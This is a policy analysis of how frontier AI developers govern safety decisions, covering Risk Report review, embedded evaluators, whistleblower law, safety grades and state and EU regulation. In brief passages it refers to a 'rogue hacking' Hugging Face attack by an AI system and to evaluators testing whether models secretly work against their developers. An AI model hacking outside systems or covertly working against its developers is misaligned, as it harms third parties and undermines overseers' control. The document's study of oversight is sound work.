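At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the safety policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development can go ahead. The officer also approves decisions about particular models and reviews major contracts. Under version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic normally sends a Risk Report and internal reviewers' criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after these two people have approved the report. The board and the Trust can therefore usually object only after a decision has been made, but decisions that rely heavily on comparisons with competitors need their approval.

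The board must approve any changes to the policy and must consult the Trust on them. The Trust has no formal veto, but it also appoints some of the directors, so it has influence beyond its written role.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the company's leaders, who decide. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board has more formal power because it can require extra safeguards or halt a release under terms OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025. OpenAI's interim head of safety systems reports to the vice president of research and safety. Stan noted in July that the company was still looking for a permanent head. An interim head may find it harder to resist a superior.

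Less is public about the other three. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework names internal councils that review its plans once a model comes close to a dangerous capability. Under Meta's 2025 framework, a leadership team can approve a release or ask for more tests and safeguards. xAI wrote in its framework that it intended to make named employees responsible for particular risks. A dash in the table means that little or nothing seems to be public on that point.

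| Developer | Who decides about a risky model | Whom the safety head reports to | What the board or trust sees | Outside review | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | – | Risk Reports, internal criticism of them, and quarterly updates on reported breaches | Risk Reports, and evaluators working inside the company | Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Company leaders; a board committee can halt a release | Vice president of research and safety | The committee oversees safety, but the detail it receives is unclear | Four outside organisations, since November | Stan; ITPro; terms with the attorneys general |
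| Google DeepMind | Company leaders, with review by internal councils | – | – | Some testing of models before release | The company's framework and model reports |
| Meta | A leadership team | – | – | – | The company's framework |
| xAI | – | – | – | – | The company's framework names risk owners only |

Nearly all these powers concern models. They let someone delay a launch or demand another safeguard, but none of the five companies seems to have given anyone the power to block the cancellation of a safety research project. Anthropic comes closest, because its Responsible Scaling Officer has to monitor whether the policy gets enough resources. That wouldn't necessarily help the lie detector, because the policy may never mention it.

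Anthropic's board would also be unlikely to hear about the lie detector through the quarterly updates, which cover reported breaches of the policy. Cancelling a project that the company never promised isn't a breach. The board could ask for a one-page list of projects cancelled or understaffed since its last meeting, but no developer appears to have published a rule requiring one.

### Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

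Outsiders have been reviewing Anthropic's risk assessments since 2025. In a pilot that year, METR received internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. For the February 2026 report, METR reviewed only the section on automated research. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the evidence included five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's own internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR saw much more than the public did, but it still depended on Anthropic for an account of what happened inside the company.

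Version 3.0 required a full outside review only when a report covered a "highly capable" model and left out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund considered these conditions narrow and suggested that Anthropic could help new reviewing organisations get started by promising to work with them. Anthropic has since done more than version 3.0 required.

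The policy has strict rules on conflicts of interest. An organisation that reviews a report can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and its reviewers can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone employed there. The last two restrictions are probably necessary in a field this small.

### The embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer instead of testing a model that it sends them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its models. An outsider with access only to a model can't check whether the company's monitoring system covers every place where staff use that model.

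Amodei pledged on 12 September 2026 to embed independent evaluators, and Altman promised that day that OpenAI would do the same. Less than a week later, more than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to be open about their access and to do no other significant business with the companies they assess. They also wanted each developer to use several organisations and let them disagree in public.

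Negotiating with evaluators was harder than making the pledges. On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have become more flexible, at least with some evaluators. The companies were worried that evaluators would pass trade secrets to rivals. This concern is legitimate, but an evaluator may need those secrets to explain why a model is dangerous.

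Anthropic announced its first arrangements on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Channel NewsAsia's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gave more of the terms the same day. OpenAI followed a month later with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Two of OpenAI's assessors have described their terms in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

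| Evaluator | Developer | What it examines | Known terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors; Anthropic can't veto findings | Channel NewsAsia |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Needs Anthropic's approval to publish | Channel NewsAsia |
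| Faculty, part of Accenture | Anthropic | Model tests, including deliberate attacks | Early stage, with more limited access than METR | Channel NewsAsia |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months; may describe its limits in public | Apollo Research |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks on site | Transluce |
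| METR | OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, mainly in the largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed | ITPro; Mother Jones, below |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | Models during training | Will publish findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's researchers | ITPro |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the strongest of the seven. Customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models are off limits, but METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public without revealing what was removed. Faculty's independence is more doubtful, because Accenture sells its clients services built on Claude and would struggle to meet the open letter's condition about other business.

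OpenAI's programme falls short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised. Apollo's staff can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts them, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told the station that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

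Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is more critical. It points out that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and has agreed different terms with each assessor. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so its tone deserves some caution, but the terms it describes come largely from the announcements. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, takes a view that seems about right. His *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors and the fact that OpenAI is doing this at all, but insists that it doesn't fulfil Altman's pledge.

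The new arrangements are still a big improvement on the earlier ones. After the Hugging Face attack, three outside researchers spent a total of six days on site investigating OpenAI. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Apollo has twice as many people and four months.

None of the six evaluators is responsible for checking which research a developer has stopped. They mostly study models, monitoring and tests. Transluce might notice if an alignment test had disappeared, and METR's staff at Anthropic could ask why the company did less alignment red-teaming than it intended. An underfunded project is harder to find, particularly at OpenAI. A researcher who has just lost a budget argument is the person most likely to mention it, but OpenAI has little reason to approve that researcher as a contact unless the evaluator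 already knows whom to request.

Evaluators also can't order a developer to do anything. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the assessments "may not amount to much" if developers ignore them when making decisions or give evaluators too little access or too few resources. Funding is generally a problem for the field because nobody has settled who should pay. METR is better placed than most, and announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

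### Staff who speak out

Employees often know about a stopped project long before any evaluator does, but they take a risk by discussing it. When OpenAI fired three researchers in October 2026, it said they had broken its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak.

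Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. Either way, the dismissals probably make other employees more careful about contacting evaluators, who depend on people volunteering information.

Under California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), a developer can't punish certain employees for telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that it has broken the law. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of serious safety incidents, and it doesn't extend to reports made to outside evaluators or journalists. Large developers must also provide a channel for anonymous internal reports.

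A researcher on the lie-detector project who thinks managers were wrong to cancel it may well not be covered, because her job was research, not managing incidents. Even if she is covered, she would need reasonable grounds to believe that the cancellation created a specific and substantial danger, which is hard to argue about a tool that didn't work yet. If she shared the details with an evaluator instead, she would have to rely on the evaluator's agreement with her employer.

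Anthropic's own policy goes further in some respects. The company promises to protect staff from retaliation if they report a suspected breach. If the report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic also promises not to use contracts that would stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. That promise would probably help the researcher criticise the cancellation, as long as she didn't reveal confidential details.

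### Independent grades

The latest independent grades come from the Future of Life Institute's summer 2026 index. The graders used public information and the companies' survey answers to grade nine developers in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival), governance and accountability, and information sharing.

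Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+. Meta rose two places to fourth, xAI fell three to seventh and Mistral came last in its first appearance. No company got an A in any area, and AFP reports that all nine were failing on existential safety. Of the six areas, existential safety is the closest to the long-term research that brings in the least money, so the low marks fit the incentives. They don't prove that incentives are the cause, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system, and even a developer that funded this work generously might have failed.

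WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reports that the graders also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, which the graders called "moving the goalposts". Graders can spot a rewritten promise because both versions are public, but they are much less likely to notice that a team lost its computing chips. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek didn't answer the survey, so the graders had to judge them on what they had published.

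A developer could also improve its grade without doing more safety work, by publishing what it already does. Disclosure lets other people check the work, but a rise of two places, like Meta's, doesn't show that a company's researchers have more time or computing power than before.

### What the laws reach

SB 53 applies to developers of the most computing-intensive models, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic spent about that much on computing and infrastructure every half hour in the first half of 2026, so the embarrassment of being sued would probably matter more than the fine.

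SB 53 allows a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a significant change. Anthropic did roughly this when it withdrew its promise to pause. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its legal duties. Breaching the better-known Responsible Scaling Policy or missing a goal on the roadmap is therefore not automatically a breach of the law. A company that made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still violate another part of SB 53.

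New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature amended it to resemble California's law, so it too centres on a published framework, but developers will have to report serious incidents within 72 hours and can be fined up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits could help considerably, because someone would check whether a developer had followed its framework before an accident exposed the problem. But if auditors only compare a vague framework with the company's records, a developer with an under-resourced research team could easily pass.

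The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models offered in Europe, with extra duties for those that pose "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm to the public or the economy. Its code of practice explains how a developer can comply. Developers who sign the code's safety chapter promise to write and follow a framework, and to give the people managing these risks suitable staff, money and computing power. The promise of resources comes closer than the American laws to addressing the problem that Superalignment had, but it concerns the risks of particular models, so a developer could properly staff its safety tests and still neglect research on models that don't exist yet. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, although it still has to comply with the Act. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, a far more serious threat than a $1 million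 fine.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia voluntarily agreed to measures that include independent outside evaluation. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its embedded assessments, so it may have had some effect. But the accord isn't a law, and a company that ignored it would face no legal penalty.

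The next table tests each of these against four failures. "Broken framework" means that a developer doesn't do what its legally required framework says.

| | Broken framework | Missed roadmap goal | Starved research team | Cancelled project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Yes | Only if the goal is also in the framework | Only if a promised test or safeguard suffers | Only if the framework depends on it |
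| RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) | Probably | As in California | As in California | As in California |
| SB 315 (Illinois, audits from 2028) | Probably, if auditors check conduct | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| EU rules | Yes | Only if the goal is also in the framework | Possibly, if the team manages a model's systemic risks | Only if a required safeguard depends on it |
| White House accord | An evaluator might notice, but there is no penalty | No | No | No |

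A law forbidding developers to cancel research would be unreasonable. Google DeepMind's team was probably right to give up most of its work on sparse autoencoders, and making the team ask a regulator first would have been absurd. Requiring developers to record what they stopped and why would be much less intrusive, and the requirement could also cover internal projects that never appear in a framework.

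Older laws may cover some promises that the new ones do not. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He blames an internal culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and counts the attack as one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified.

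Bonta also argues that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). If courts accept this kind of argument, a promise could have legal force even when it appears only in a blog post, as OpenAI's 20% computing pledge did. The state would still have to show that the promise was misleading, so precise promises would be legally riskier than vague ones, and some companies might respond by promising less.

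OpenAI faces possible penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (Bonk, 2026). Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to, and a judge to order changes in how the company works. Such an order could matter more than the money because, if it required particular safeguards, OpenAI couldn't drop them in a quarterly budget or rewrite them before a launch without going back to court.
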